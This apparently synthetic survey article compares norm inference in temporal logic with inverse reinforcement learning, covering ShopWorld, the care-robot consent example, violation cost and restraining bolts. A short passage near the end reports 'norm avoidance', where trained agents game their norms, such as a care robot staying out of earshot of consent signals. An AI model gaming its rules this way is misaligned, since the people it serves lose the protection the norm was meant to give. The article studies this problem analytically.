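# Learning explicit norms from observed behaviour as an alternative to learning reward functions

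## Norms, reward functions and learning from demonstrations

Norm inference is the task of recovering an explicit rule from records of how people or machines behave. It is one way of learning from demonstrations, where a system (the learner) watches another agent (the demonstrator) and works out how to act, without anyone programming the behaviour by hand. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which explains the demonstrator's behaviour by a reward function. This function gives a number to each state or step, and the demonstrator presumably tries to make the total large. Norm inference explains the same behaviour by a sentence in a formal language, such as "never leave the shop with goods you have not paid for". A group at Tufts University proposed it in 2017 and 2018 as an alternative to IRL for machines that must learn social and moral norms.

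In ShopWorld, a toy example from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, a customer can pick up a trinket from a shelf, put it down, buy it or leave the shop. Suppose a learner watches thirty customers, each of whom picks up the trinket, pays and leaves. A reward learner might assign +30 to being outside with a trinket one has bought, −40 to being outside with one that one has not, and 0 to being outside with nothing. (These numbers are invented, and many other reward functions would fit the same behaviour.) A norm learner would produce the single rule that, at all times, anyone outside with the trinket has paid for it. The reward function also accounts for why the customers wanted the trinket, which the rule does not. But the rule forbids leaving without paying, whereas the reward function only attaches a penalty that other rewards could outweigh.

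### States, policies and rewards

Both methods usually describe the demonstrator's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting step by step under chance. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, write it as a list of six things, ⟨S, A, P, γ, s₀, R⟩. S is a finite set of states; in the shop, a state records whether the trinket is on the shelf, whether the customer holds it, whether she has bought it and whether she is still inside. A is a finite set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and s₀ is the state in which the agent starts. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the agent tries to maximise

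R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

"Markov" means that the agent's next state depends only on its present state and action, not on how it got there. The reward also depends only on the latest transition.

In ShopWorld, for instance, the shopper has 50 dollars. The trinket costs 30 and is worth 60 to her, each step in the shop carries a penalty of 0.1, and she loses 100 if staff catch her stealing. Ignoring the step penalty, buying is worth 30, and stealing is worth 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. A shopper who maximises reward therefore steals whenever that chance is below 30 per cent. The reward function penalises getting caught, but nothing in it marks theft as forbidden.

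A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) that an agent takes action a when it is in state s. A policy can also depend on the agent's whole history, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. But in an MDP with rewards of this kind, some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any other. Much of the dispute over whether to learn rewards or norms stems from this fact.

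The learner observes a set of trajectories, each a finite sequence of states and actions that ends in a final state. For example, an honest customer picks up a trinket when it is on the shelf, buys it when it is in hand, and leaves when it is bought, so the final state is being outside.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, whereas IRL starts from trajectories and an MDP without a reward function and looks for a reward function R that makes the observed behaviour close to optimal. This requirement is weak on its own, since a function that gives 0 to everything makes all behaviour optimal. IRL algorithms therefore add a further criterion, typically that the reward function should separate the demonstrator from an agent acting at random as sharply as possible. Kasenberg and colleagues worked with the original IRL algorithm, which Andrew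 Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, and there are now many others.

### What makes a rule a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow it (prevalence) and enough of them demand of one another that they follow it (normative demand). The second condition distinguishes norms from things people do regularly without being required to.

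In their café example, many people take milk in their coffee but do not demand it of each other, so taking milk is a widespread preference. Standing in line to order is a norm, because the other customers expect it. Normative demand also separates norms from goals and collective habits. Values such as fairness or dignity differ from norms in that they bear on many kinds of action across many situations, while a norm prescribes what to do in a particular one. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the answers were specific to one scene. Demand comes in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", which a yes-or-no rule does not capture.

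Researchers disagree about whether punishment belongs in the definition of a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar norms, defines a norm as a public division of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can see. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out because a community might keep a norm so well that it never has to punish anyone. The choice affects what a learner can find, since reprimands show up in a record of events, whereas a shared expectation that everyone meets leaves little trace. The broader definition, without sanctions, suits the Tufts work better because the trajectories in that work contain states and actions but no reprimands.

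Malle and colleagues distinguish complying with a norm from merely behaving as the norm requires. To comply, an agent must know that people follow the norm and demand that others follow it, and must act as it does for that reason. A robot that ends up in a queue by copying the customers ahead of it does not yet meet that standard.

### Rules in temporal logic

A machine needs a notation for the norms it learns. The Tufts group chose linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. LTL uses propositions, such as "paid" or "outside", which are either true or false in a given state. A labelling function lists the propositions that are true in each state of the MDP. Formulas combine propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four operators that refer to time.

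| Operator | Meaning | A social rule | The rule as a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (always) | now and at every later step | Never be outside with a trinket you have not paid for | G ¬(outside ∧ holding ∧ ¬paid) |
| F (eventually) | now or at some later step | Whatever you borrow, bring it back | G (borrowed → F returned) |
| X (next) | at the next step | If you bump into someone, apologise at once | G (bumped → X apologised) |
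| U (until) | the second statement comes true at some point, and the first holds until then | Once you join the queue, stay in it until someone serves you | G (joined → (inQueue U served)) |

All four formulas begin with G because a social rule normally stays in force. Kasenberg and Scheutz searched only formulas of this form.

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence, but every recording is finite. A recording that ends before the borrower has returned the book does not break the second rule in the table, because she may still return it later. No recording can prove that a rule beginning with G will always hold. A method that scores formulas against recordings therefore has to assume something about what happens after they end. LTL also has no symbols for "obligatory" or "permitted", although other logics do. An LTL formula describes a course of events, and its user decides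 to treat that course as required.

### Norm inference and norm planning

Kasenberg and colleagues define norm inference by analogy with IRL. Given a logical language, an MDP (with or without its rewards) and a set of trajectories, the learner must find a statement φ in that language such that the trajectories approximate the behaviour of an agent trying to satisfy φ. They chose the term "norm inference" because "norm learning" also covers other methods, such as telling a robot the rule in English.

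The words "approximate" and "attempting" allow for error, since demonstrators make mistakes and, in a stochastic environment, a rule can be broken even when the agent does everything right. Like the definition of IRL, this definition also allows trivial solutions. Every trajectory satisfies the formula "always true", just as every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz deal with this much as IRL methods do, by looking for formulas that the demonstrator satisfies and random behaviour does not. Among formulas that do this equally well, they prefer shorter ones.

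The companion problem, norm planning, is to act in a given MDP so as to satisfy a statement φ as well as possible. Norm planning relates to norm inference as reinforcement learning relates to IRL. A planner turns a norm into behaviour, and inference turns behaviour back into a norm, which another planner can then use. Both can also use the same measure of how severe a violation is. A planner needs this measure when it cannot avoid every violation, and the learner can use it to judge how badly a recording fits a candidate rule.

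Current language models are much better at planning around a known norm than at inferring one. In NormGym, a model steers a newcomer for 200 steps through a simulated café or shop whose other occupants are subject to a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. It must then run errands there without breaking the norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its errands with no violation in 55.3 per cent of test episodes on the layout it had learned in. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 per cent, but 90.7 per cent when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having worked it out. The task is somewhat broader than norm inference in the 2018 sense, because the newcomer sees the sanctions that violators receive and runs its own errands while it learns.

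The 2018 definition of a norm is looser than the word suggests. Under it, a learner that watches a café full of people who take milk in their coffee could correctly return G (coffee → X milk), because their behaviour approximates that of agents attempting to satisfy the formula. The 2019 definition excludes this rule because nobody demands that people follow it. Norm inference finds rules that fit behaviour, but trajectories alone may not show whether a community expects its members to follow them.

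### Where the proposal came from

The proposal responded to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a research agenda that accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The agenda suggested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one approach that might be viable for building systems that acquire values as they run. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark worried that a system can meet its formal requirements and still do the wrong thing. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible will, if it can empty its own container, dump the dirt and clean it up again. They also thought that writing out human preferences in full may not be practical for systems that act across many domains. For example, nobody can yet write a utility function that covers an entire body of law, and even a literal rendering would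 work badly, because legislators count on people to interpret the law case by case in light of values they already hold. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a different problem, since a very capable system might take control of its own reward signal.

That endorsement is modest, about a sentence among several options, but Arnold and colleagues treated IRL as the leading proposal for aligning machines with human values and argued that it was ethically inadequate on its own. They held that a system answerable to other people must be able to account for what it does, and that a reward function gives it little basis for doing so. They agreed with Russell and colleagues that programming all of morality by hand was hopeless. In effect, they separated two choices: whether a system's standards come from a programmer or from observation, and whether the system stores them as rules or as numbers. A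 system might therefore learn rules from observation, and they pointed to grammatical inference, techniques for reconstructing a finite automaton (a simple machine that accepts some sequences and rejects others) from examples of the sequences it accepts.

Software engineers had already used related methods to recover temporal-logic rules from the logs of running programs. Kasenberg and Scheutz applied the idea to agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes, producing the Tufts programme's first algorithm. The 2018 paper then named the task and contrasted it with IRL.

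### Three claims for explicit norms

Kasenberg and colleagues say that norms specified explicitly in a logical language are easier for people to interpret than rewards, generalise better, and need not be Markovian. Norms specified by an algorithm may or may not have the same advantages.

The Markov property limits which norms a reward function can express, because some norms depend on the past. For example, a care robot should help only while the patient's last signal was one of consent. If the state does not record that signal, no reward function over those states will produce the right behaviour. Defenders of IRL reply that the designer should put the signal into the state. The two sides then disagree about whether a designer can know beforehand which parts of the past will matter. The first experiments did not test this limit. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could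 express the true rule in both of their 2017 test problems, and that IRL would probably have found it sooner.

Interpretability means that a person can read what the system has learned, and correct it. The submitted version of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* criticises reward-based learners because they "cannot express what they have learned", only that some action is the best one in this context. A person can at least inspect a formula, though it may be hard to understand. For a cleaning robot, the 2017 search sometimes returned G ((G ⊤) U roomClean), where ⊤ means "true". This is a roundabout way of writing G (F roomClean), which means that at every moment, the room will be clean then or later.

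Explicit norms are said to generalise because a rule about propositions applies wherever those propositions do, including in states that no demonstrator visited. "Never leave with unpaid goods" covers a shop the learner has not seen. But the Tufts researchers also credit IRL with generalising. Arnold and colleagues say that people rightly admire it for generalising to unseen states, and object only that it cannot choose which states it observes. Kasenberg and Scheutz go further and describe their own method as combining the readability of logic with the generalisability of IRL. Both methods also need someone to supply the vocabulary, either as propositions for the formula or as features for the reward function. A rule about payment will not carry over to a new shop if the learner cannot tell who has paid there.

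## Whether a reward function can express what a norm expresses

Of the three claims for explicit norms, only the claim about history comes with an argument that IRL must fail however much data it has. The argument that Kasenberg and colleagues made in 2018 has four premises:

1. Under some norms, the right action depends on an earlier event that the present state does not record.
2. Standard IRL infers a Markovian reward function over whatever states the designer supplies.
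3. For any such reward function, some policy that depends only on the present state (a memoryless policy) earns as much as any other.
4. No memoryless policy obeys the norms in premise 1.

An apprentice that infers a reward function and maximises it will therefore fail to learn these norms. Premise 3 is a theorem about MDPs, and premise 2 follows from what "standard" means here. The argument is most likely to fail at premises 1 and 4, because whether they hold for a particular norm depends on what the designer includes in the state.

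A year earlier, Arnold and colleagues had described a three-state MDP in which all four premises hold. From s₀ and s₂ the agent can only move to s₁, where it chooses between a₁, which leads to s₂, and a₂, which leads to s₀. One norm requires an agent that came from s₀ to go on to s₂. Another forbids an agent that came from s₂ from returning there. An obedient agent therefore alternates between a₁ and a₂, so it has to remember which state it came from.

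Arnold and colleagues' claim that any memoryless policy fails half the time is correct for an agent that flips a fair coin at s₁, but an agent that always makes the same choice fails more often. If it always picks a₁, it arrives from s₂ on every visit after the first and breaks the second norm each time. If it always picks a₂, it breaks the first norm on every visit. A reward function can make alternating optimal only by making a₁ and a₂ equally good, and then the learner has no reason to alternate. So the example works, but Arnold and colleagues expected critics to call it contrived, and the 2018 paper used a more realistic one.

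### The care robot

A robot looks after an ailing person who wants care at some times and not at others. The person signals only now and then, so the robot has to keep acting on the last signal. Each state records three propositions: whether the robot gave care at the previous step (careGiven), whether the person is giving consent at this moment (consentGiven), and whether the person is withdrawing it (consentWithdrawn). Each signal arrives with probability 0.1 per step, and the two never arrive together. The robot can either care or not care. The norm is

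G ((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

In words, once the person consents, the robot gives care at every step until the person withdraws consent, and then gives none until the person consents again. The X is there because care given now shows up in the next state.

In each trial, a planner that already had this formula produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. A standard IRL program inferred a reward function from them, and Kasenberg and colleagues ran the resulting policy for another 30 trajectories of the same length. Over 500 trials, the policy did the wrong thing (caring without consent, or withholding care that the person wanted) in 30 to 70 per cent of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the same problem. They say it could find the formula in principle, but that the search would take a long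 time because the formula is so complex.

Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this result to the Markov property, but their set-up suggests a different cause, which they do not discuss. The state contains careGiven, which can serve as a memory of the last signal. Suppose the robot obeys any signal it receives and otherwise repeats its last action. If it has obeyed so far, it was giving care at the last step exactly when the last signal was consent, so repeating that action is correct. (A robot that made a mistake would repeat it until the next signal.) The policy depends only on the present state and never breaks the norm, so Premise 4 is false of the example.

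IRL failed because of the features it had to work with. The test used one feature for each of the six states, so the reward could depend on where the robot was but not on what it did there. In this MDP, the next state depends only on the action, since caring makes careGiven true, not caring makes it false, and the signals arrive at random either way. The value of taking action a in state s is

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | a) V(s′)

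where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. The first term is the same for both actions, and the second does not depend on s. A reward on states alone therefore favours the same action everywhere, or neither. A robot that always cares, or never does, is wrong about half the time, which is the middle of the range that Kasenberg and colleagues report.

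A reward on state-action pairs would have worked. It would give the robot 1 point for caring when the person consents, 1 for not caring when the person withdraws consent, 1 for repeating its last action when there is no signal, and 0 otherwise. The compliant policy would get a point at every step, and each departure from it would forfeit one. This reward function is Markovian, and the definition of R in the 2018 paper allows it.

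The example is easily repaired, though, by removing careGiven from the state and writing the norm in terms of the robot's actions, so that the robot observes only whether a signal is arriving now. No signal arrives in 80 per cent of steps. In those steps the last signal is equally likely to have been either one, so a memoryless policy is wrong half the time, and it errs in about 40 per cent of all steps even if it obeys every signal. No Markovian reward function over these states helps, whereas a robot that remembers the last signal makes no mistakes, so the 2018 conclusion holds for this version of the example.

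Kasenberg and colleagues also tested the opposite mismatch, where the learner looks for a norm but the demonstrator is maximising a reward. They gave each cell of a 4 × 4 grid a random reward and inferred a norm from the behaviour of an agent that collected as much reward as it could. In many of the 50 trials, an agent following the inferred norm earned nearly as much as the demonstrator. They conclude that looking for norms is the safer choice, because the learner loses little reward when the demonstrator isn't following any. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because a 16-cell grid with a proposition for every cell is about as easy a case as one could choose.

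### Automata as memory

Norm inference tracks history with a finite automaton, which reads the propositions true at each step and changes state accordingly. Software can build one from any LTL formula. For the consent norm, the automaton has to distinguish three situations: there has been no signal yet, the last signal was consent, or the last signal was withdrawal. It also has to record whether the robot has broken the rule. It doesn't need to remember anything else, however long the history gets.

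The learner then combines the automaton with the MDP to form a product MDP, in which each state pairs a state of the world with a state of the automaton. The right action now depends only on the current pair, so the problem is Markovian again and ordinary planning methods apply.

But a reward function can use the same product. A Markovian reward function over these pairs expresses the norm exactly if it rewards care when the last signal was consent, and leaving the person alone when it was withdrawal. This approach works in general. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) cites a 1996 theorem by Fahiem Bacchus and colleagues that if rewards depend on histories and one can find an equivalent ordinary MDP with a larger state space, an optimal policy for the larger model is also optimal for the original problem. Reward machines,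 which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. A reward machine is an automaton whose current state determines which rewards the agent receives.

Some reward function can therefore express the consent norm, and the dispute is about who supplies the automaton. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding the last signal to the state would fix their example, but they argue that anyone who expects such additions to work in general must assume one of three things.

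- **The designer will foresee which facts about the past matter.** They answer that knowing this for a norm one has not yet learned is virtually the same as knowing the norm, which would make IRL unnecessary.
- **The state will contain everything about the past that could matter.** The only safe choice is then the entire history. The agent would never be in the same state twice, and the set of states would be infinite.
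- **The system will work out for itself what to remember while it learns the reward.** They answer that this is exactly what norm inference does.

The first reply is too strong. A designer may know that consent matters without knowing whether it lapses after an hour or covers every kind of care. If the last signal and its age are recorded, those questions can be answered from the data. The reply is more convincing for norms that nobody foresaw. Norm inference also depends on someone having supplied the right propositions, but these need only describe the present, because the temporal operators build the references to the past.

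Kasenberg and colleagues concede quite a lot in the third reply. They accept that other methods could learn a memory and a reward function together, for instance by using the internal state of a recurrent neural network (a network that carries information forward from step to step). They object that people could not read such a network's memory. Arnold and colleagues took a similar position in 2017. They suggested that a system could store its whole history and group morally similar states, or split a state in two when the past makes a moral difference, but said that either process would have to come from outside IRL.

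### Limits that have nothing to do with memory

Markovian rewards have other limits, even when the desired policy is memoryless. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task without mentioning reward, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward function captures. In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward function over grid positions makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

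Under a reward function, optimal actions in different states can be mixed freely. Suppose two customers with identical claims keep coming to a shop counter, and fairness requires the clerk to treat them alike. The clerk may refund both or neither. If the reward function makes both of these policies optimal, then "refund" and "refuse" are both optimal for each customer, so a clerk who refunds one and refuses the other does equally well. An LTL formula can state the rule for any day on which both customers come: G (claim → refund) ∨ G (claim → ¬refund).

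This limit matters less in practice than the one about history, because a designer who only needs a fair clerk can pick one of the fair policies and reward it. That option isn't available in the repaired care example, where no memoryless policy is acceptable.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had one under a looser standard, which requires acceptable policies to have higher value than unacceptable ones but not to be equal in value. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function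 in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them.

These results do not settle the matter in favour of logic, because, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, they concern reward functions that are Markovian over the environment's own states. An automaton avoids this restriction by changing the states over which the reward is defined. Using several reward functions together also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markovian reward functions characterises it. Part of the limit on a single reward function therefore comes from combining several standards into one number.

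### Rewarding compliance and punishing violation

Even with the right memory, a designer can get the rewards wrong. The restraining bolt, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues published in 2019, pairs each temporal-logic formula with a reward that an agent collects when its history so far satisfies the formula. Neufeld and colleagues found in 2024 that this method can fail for conditional duties. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a duty to stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a car collects the reward at every step without pedestrians. It may therefore learn to prolong its journey instead of arriving.

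In the worked example from 2024, a merchant earns 50 points for gathering a resource and 100 for each one it delivers to market, but it must not cut wood. The designer gives it a bonus r for every step in which it obeys the ban. With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant obeys the ban only if r exceeds 103.14. But the merchant can also stay among bandits, trying in vain to escape and collecting r at each step, until the episode ends with a 50-point penalty. The trip to market is worth more than staying only if r is below 59.99. No bonus meets both conditions, so the merchant either breaks the ban or procrastinates.

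Neufeld and colleagues solve this by punishing violations instead, in what they call a normative restraining bolt. With the same figures, any penalty above 103.14 works, because standing still no longer earns anything. The two schemes differ only by a constant r at each step, which makes no difference when every episode has the same length but matters when the agent can prolong the episode. This is also a problem for IRL, because demonstrations of equal length, like those in the Tufts experiments, cannot show whether the demonstrator was earning a bonus for compliance or avoiding a penalty for violation. An apprentice that infers the bonus may procrastinate once it can control the length of the episode.

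In 2024, the size of the penalties was set by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and computes the smallest penalties that enforce a given order of priority. It proves that the resulting policy minimises violations, subject to that order. In one case, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. Computing the penalties took about two and a half hours and gave 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, presumably because the merchant has other reasons to go to market. Ranking these norms by the size of their penalties would therefore reverse their priorities.

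In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) have since applied the method to a version of Pac-Man, where a table of values would be far too large. They give a neural network the state of the game and the current state of each automaton, and search for good penalties by sampling. Under a ban on eating ghosts, violations fell from about 3.6 per game to fewer than 0.01. A second rule required the player to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, so the automaton had to record whether the player had already eaten one. With the better of two training algorithms, the player broke this rule in about 6 per cent of games, compared with 73 per cent without the penalty.

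An agent trained with penalties and an automaton can therefore learn a rule that depends on past events. But in all of this work, a person wrote the rule first, and the rewards were derived from it. IRL would have to recover both the rewards and the memory they depend on from behaviour alone.

Penalties also leave loopholes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which a trained agent games its norms, and compares it to reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend). For example, a care robot that loses points only for acting against a signal might learn to stay out of earshot. Writing the norm as a formula does not prevent this, because a robot that never registers a signal of either kind satisfies the formula whatever it does.

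### Reward models that read whole transcripts

The 2018 argument was about reward functions over short lists of states. Developers now commonly train language models with reward models, neural networks that take a prompt and a whole response, or a whole conversation, and return a single score. Premise 2 is not true of such a network, because it can give a lower score to an assistant that carried on after the user said no, however much earlier that was. The results of Abel and colleagues on ranking trajectories do not apply either, because they concern scores that add up step by step. A function that can give any number to any complete transcript can reproduce any consistent ranking of a finite set of transcripts.

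This amounts to treating the entire history as the state, which Kasenberg and colleagues dismissed as intractable. They were right about methods that learn a separate value for every state, since no history ever recurs. But a neural network can apply what it learned from one transcript to similar ones. It may still learn the wrong thing, for example by reacting to the word "no" instead of tracking whose consent stands, and the score alone would not be enough to tell the difference. The argument therefore no longer proves impossibility here, but it is still unclear whether the network has learned the right rule and how anyone would find out.

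The old problem does return when a relevant fact lies outside the transcript. If a patient withdrew consent in last week's session and the record covers only today's, the reward model cannot take the withdrawal into account, and someone again has to decide what to carry forward. The problem with the two customers also remains if each transcript contains only one of them. A clerk who refunds one and refuses the other then produces two transcripts that are each faultless. No way of scoring single transcripts can make both fair policies optimal without making the clerk's policy optimal too. An LTL formula has the same limitation, because it is also true or false of one sequence at a time.

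## Scoring a rule by how far behaviour breaks it, and weighing rules that conflict

A learner searching for a rule needs a way to judge candidates. The simplest test is whether the demonstrator ever broke the rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz considered this test in 2017 and found it too coarse. Under the rule "the room is always clean", a robot that misses one crumb for one minute fails just as a robot that never cleans does. The test would also reject the true rule whenever bad luck made the demonstrator break it.

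### Violation cost

They replaced the test with a violation cost. This is the discounted number of time steps that someone would have to strike out of a trajectory for the rest of it to satisfy the rule. For a trajectory τ and a formula φ,

Viol(τ, φ) = the smallest possible value of Σ γᵗ, summed over the struck-out steps t,

provided that what remains of τ satisfies φ. Suppose the rule is "always p", the discount factor is 0.9, and p is true except at steps 2 and 5, counting from 0. Striking out those two steps is enough, and nothing cheaper will do, so the cost is 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 0.81 + 0.59 = 1.40. A trajectory that satisfies the rule costs 0. If p is false for ever, the cost is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which is the maximum.

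The measure is less intuitive when a rule links one moment to another, because striking out a step makes the steps on either side of it consecutive. Suppose anyone who bumps into someone must apologise at the next step. A customer bumps into someone at step 3 and apologises at step 5, one step late. Striking out step 4 puts the apology straight after the bump, for a penalty of 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If the customer never apologises, the repair with the smallest penalty is to strike out the bump itself, for 0.9³ = 0.73, so a slightly late apology is penalised nearly as much as no apology.

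Violation cost measures how long a breach lasts and when it happens, but not how much it matters. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) say that duration is probably not what makes breaches of real moral norms bad. They expect that other measures could replace duration without much change to the method.

### Choosing which steps to skip

A recording of eleven states has 2,048 possible sets of steps to strike out, and longer recordings soon have too many to try. The 2017 algorithm avoids trying every set by running the rule's automaton alongside the MDP, as in the product described earlier, and letting the agent suspend the rule at any step. Suspending the rule adds a discounted penalty of 1 and leaves the automaton in its previous state. Otherwise, the automaton reads the new state as usual.

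The automaton for "always p" has two states, intact and broken, and cannot return from broken to intact. If p is false at step 2, the agent can let the automaton read this and break the rule, or accept a penalty of 0.81 and stay intact. At each step, the algorithm records the lowest total penalty for reaching each automaton state. It needs only these totals to process the next step, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the recording.

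The same device gives the expected cost of a whole policy. If V(s, q) is the cost from state s of the world and state q of the automaton, then

V(s, q) = Σ π(s, a) Σ P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′)}

where the sums run over actions and next states, and q′ is the automaton's state after it reads s′. The first option in the braces is to suspend the rule and the second is to keep it in force. The algorithm applies this equation repeatedly until the values settle. It also gives the maximum cost to any pair from which the agent can no longer satisfy the rule, even by suspending it. Otherwise it could always choose to keep the rule in force and never pay anything.

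Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts at random after a recording ends. They admit that this is probably false, but assuming that the demonstrator kept trying to obey would make every candidate rule look better than the evidence warrants.

### What happened and what the demonstrator tried to do

The state-based score of a rule is the total violation cost of the recordings minus a baseline, the cost that an agent acting at random would incur over the same number of attempts. Lower scores are better. The empty rule "always true" scores 0, since neither the demonstrator nor the random agent ever breaks it. An impossible rule should also score 0, because both break it at every step.

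This score uses only the states that the demonstrator passed through, so bad luck counts against the demonstrator. The action-based score uses the demonstrator's actions instead. For each pair of world state and automaton state in the recordings, the algorithm lists the actions that the demonstrator took there. It then calculates the expected violation cost for an agent that picks at random from that list, or from all available actions where there is no record. Again it subtracts the cost of acting at random throughout. The demonstrator still gets credit for an action that was the best available but failed.

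Whichever score it uses, the algorithm also tries to minimise the number of symbols in the formula. These objectives can conflict, since a longer formula can fit better. The algorithm therefore returns every formula that no other formula beats on both objectives (a Pareto-efficient set), and a person makes the final choice.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so Kasenberg and Scheutz search by genetic programming. Over 50 generations, the program swaps parts between formulas in a population of 100, makes random changes and favours the best. They ran it 20 times for each problem and each score. The search manipulates formulas as strings of symbols without using their meaning, which Kasenberg and Scheutz list as one reason it is slow.

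### SlimChance and CleaningWorld

SlimChance has two states, good and bad, and two actions, trying and not trying. Trying leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one, while not trying always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator follows the rule G good, "always be in the good state", so it always tries and almost always fails. The learner saw three recordings of ten actions each.

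With the state-based score, the true rule appeared among the results in 2 of the 20 runs. In the other 18, the search returned only G ⊥, a rule that nobody can satisfy because ⊥ means "false". With the action-based score, the true rule appeared in all 20.

The state-based score is unreliable here because a demonstrator who tries 30 times has a 74 per cent chance of never succeeding, and G good would then score slightly worse than the empty rule. In these recordings, however, the demonstrator succeeded once, which by the definition should have put G good clearly ahead of G ⊥. Kasenberg and Scheutz report practically the same score for both, about −0.31, and do not explain the tie, so part of the failure may come from the implementation.

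In the action-based result, the true rule, G good, fit less well than a weaker rule. It scored −0.46, while "good now or at the next step" scored −0.94, because each success satisfies the weaker rule for two steps. G good stayed on the algorithm's list only because it is shorter. The algorithm listed it every time, but someone who cared mainly about fit would have picked a different rule.

CleaningWorld is a larger problem, with 77 states and 5 actions. A vacuum robot starts with five units of dirt on the floor and three units of battery. Its rule is to keep vacuuming until the room is clean, but it has to stop to recharge. Nothing in the problem is random, so the three recordings were identical. The scores explain why the search never returned the true rule.

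| Rule | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 |
| G (F roomClean) | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 |
| G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), the true rule | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 |

"At every moment, the room will be clean then or later" displaces the true rule because it is shorter and fits better by either score. Both of the shorter rules appeared in every run. Kasenberg and Scheutz say these rules are arguably better descriptions, because an agent that follows them does exactly what the demonstrator did. That is reasonable for this room, but the true rule requires an activity while the shorter ones require a result, and recordings from one room cannot show which the demonstrator was following.

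The room is never clean in the recordings, which end with one unit of dirt still on the floor. The rules about a clean room score well because the scoring assumes that the agent acts randomly after the recordings end. A random agent that starts with a nearly clean room and a charged battery has a good chance of finishing the job, whereas one that starts from the beginning will probably run its battery flat first.

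The search took about three to six minutes on SlimChance. On CleaningWorld it took over five hours with the state-based score and about nine hours with the action-based one. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method intractable for much larger problems.

They concede that IRL would probably have solved both tasks sooner, since it would only have had to find a high reward for being in the good state or for the room being clean. They offer the two experiments as evidence that norm inference can work at all.

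### Several norms at once

The 2017 algorithm explains all of a demonstrator's behaviour with a single formula, but people follow many norms, and these can conflict. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the agent has no chance of obeying all its norms at once. In such a situation, a planner cannot choose between policies by maximising the probability of full compliance, because that probability is zero for every policy.

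Conflicts are also awkward for logic. In standard systems of deontic logic, which have symbols for "obligatory" and "permitted", two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, avoid this by not drawing inferences from the norms at all. They give each norm φᵢ a positive weight wᵢ and look for the policy with the lowest expected total

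w₁ · Viol(τ, φ₁) + w₂ · Viol(τ, φ₂) + …

The agent can suspend each norm separately at each step, and pays that norm's weight when it does.

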